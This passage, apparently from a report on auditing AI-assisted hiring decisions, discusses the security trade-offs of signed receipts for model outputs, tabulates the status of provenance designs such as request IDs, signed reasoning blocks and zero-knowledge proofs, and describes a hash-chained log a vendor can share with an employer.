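A store of CVs and scores will attract hackers whether or not its entries are signed. Receipts reduce the number of copies, since the provider can delete the text and still help to verify it later. But they make stolen data more valuable, because a thief who also had the salts and receipts could prove that embarrassing text was real. The vendor should keep the salts apart from the text and delete both when the retention period ends. The provider's signing key would also be a target, since anyone who stole it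 could forge receipts.

### What companies can use now

The table shows how far each design had progressed by late 2026, or by the latest date for which there is good evidence.

| Design | Status |
|---|---|
| Request IDs and token counts | In use at the main providers |
| OpenTelemetry's common fields | In use, but still a draft with no official release in August |
| Signed blocks of reasoning | In use at Anthropic and Google, for their own checks |
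| Hash-chained audit trail for language models | Open-source prototype |
| Signed receipt for each answer | Proposal, with a prototype tested on a simulator; not offered by the four companies surveyed in May |
| Secure hardware that identifies the model | Hardware on sale; not offered through the four companies' model APIs in May |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Research on small models |
| *FlashProve-Next* | Research paper |
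| Verifiable identities for software | Published standards |
| Verifiable records of handovers between agents | Proposal |

The vendor and the employer can build a record without waiting for the model provider. The vendor can save the text and the request IDs, link its log entries in a hash chain and send the employer the latest hash each evening. The employer could then detect any later change to the entries covered by that hash, but would still have to trust what the vendor wrote before sending it.
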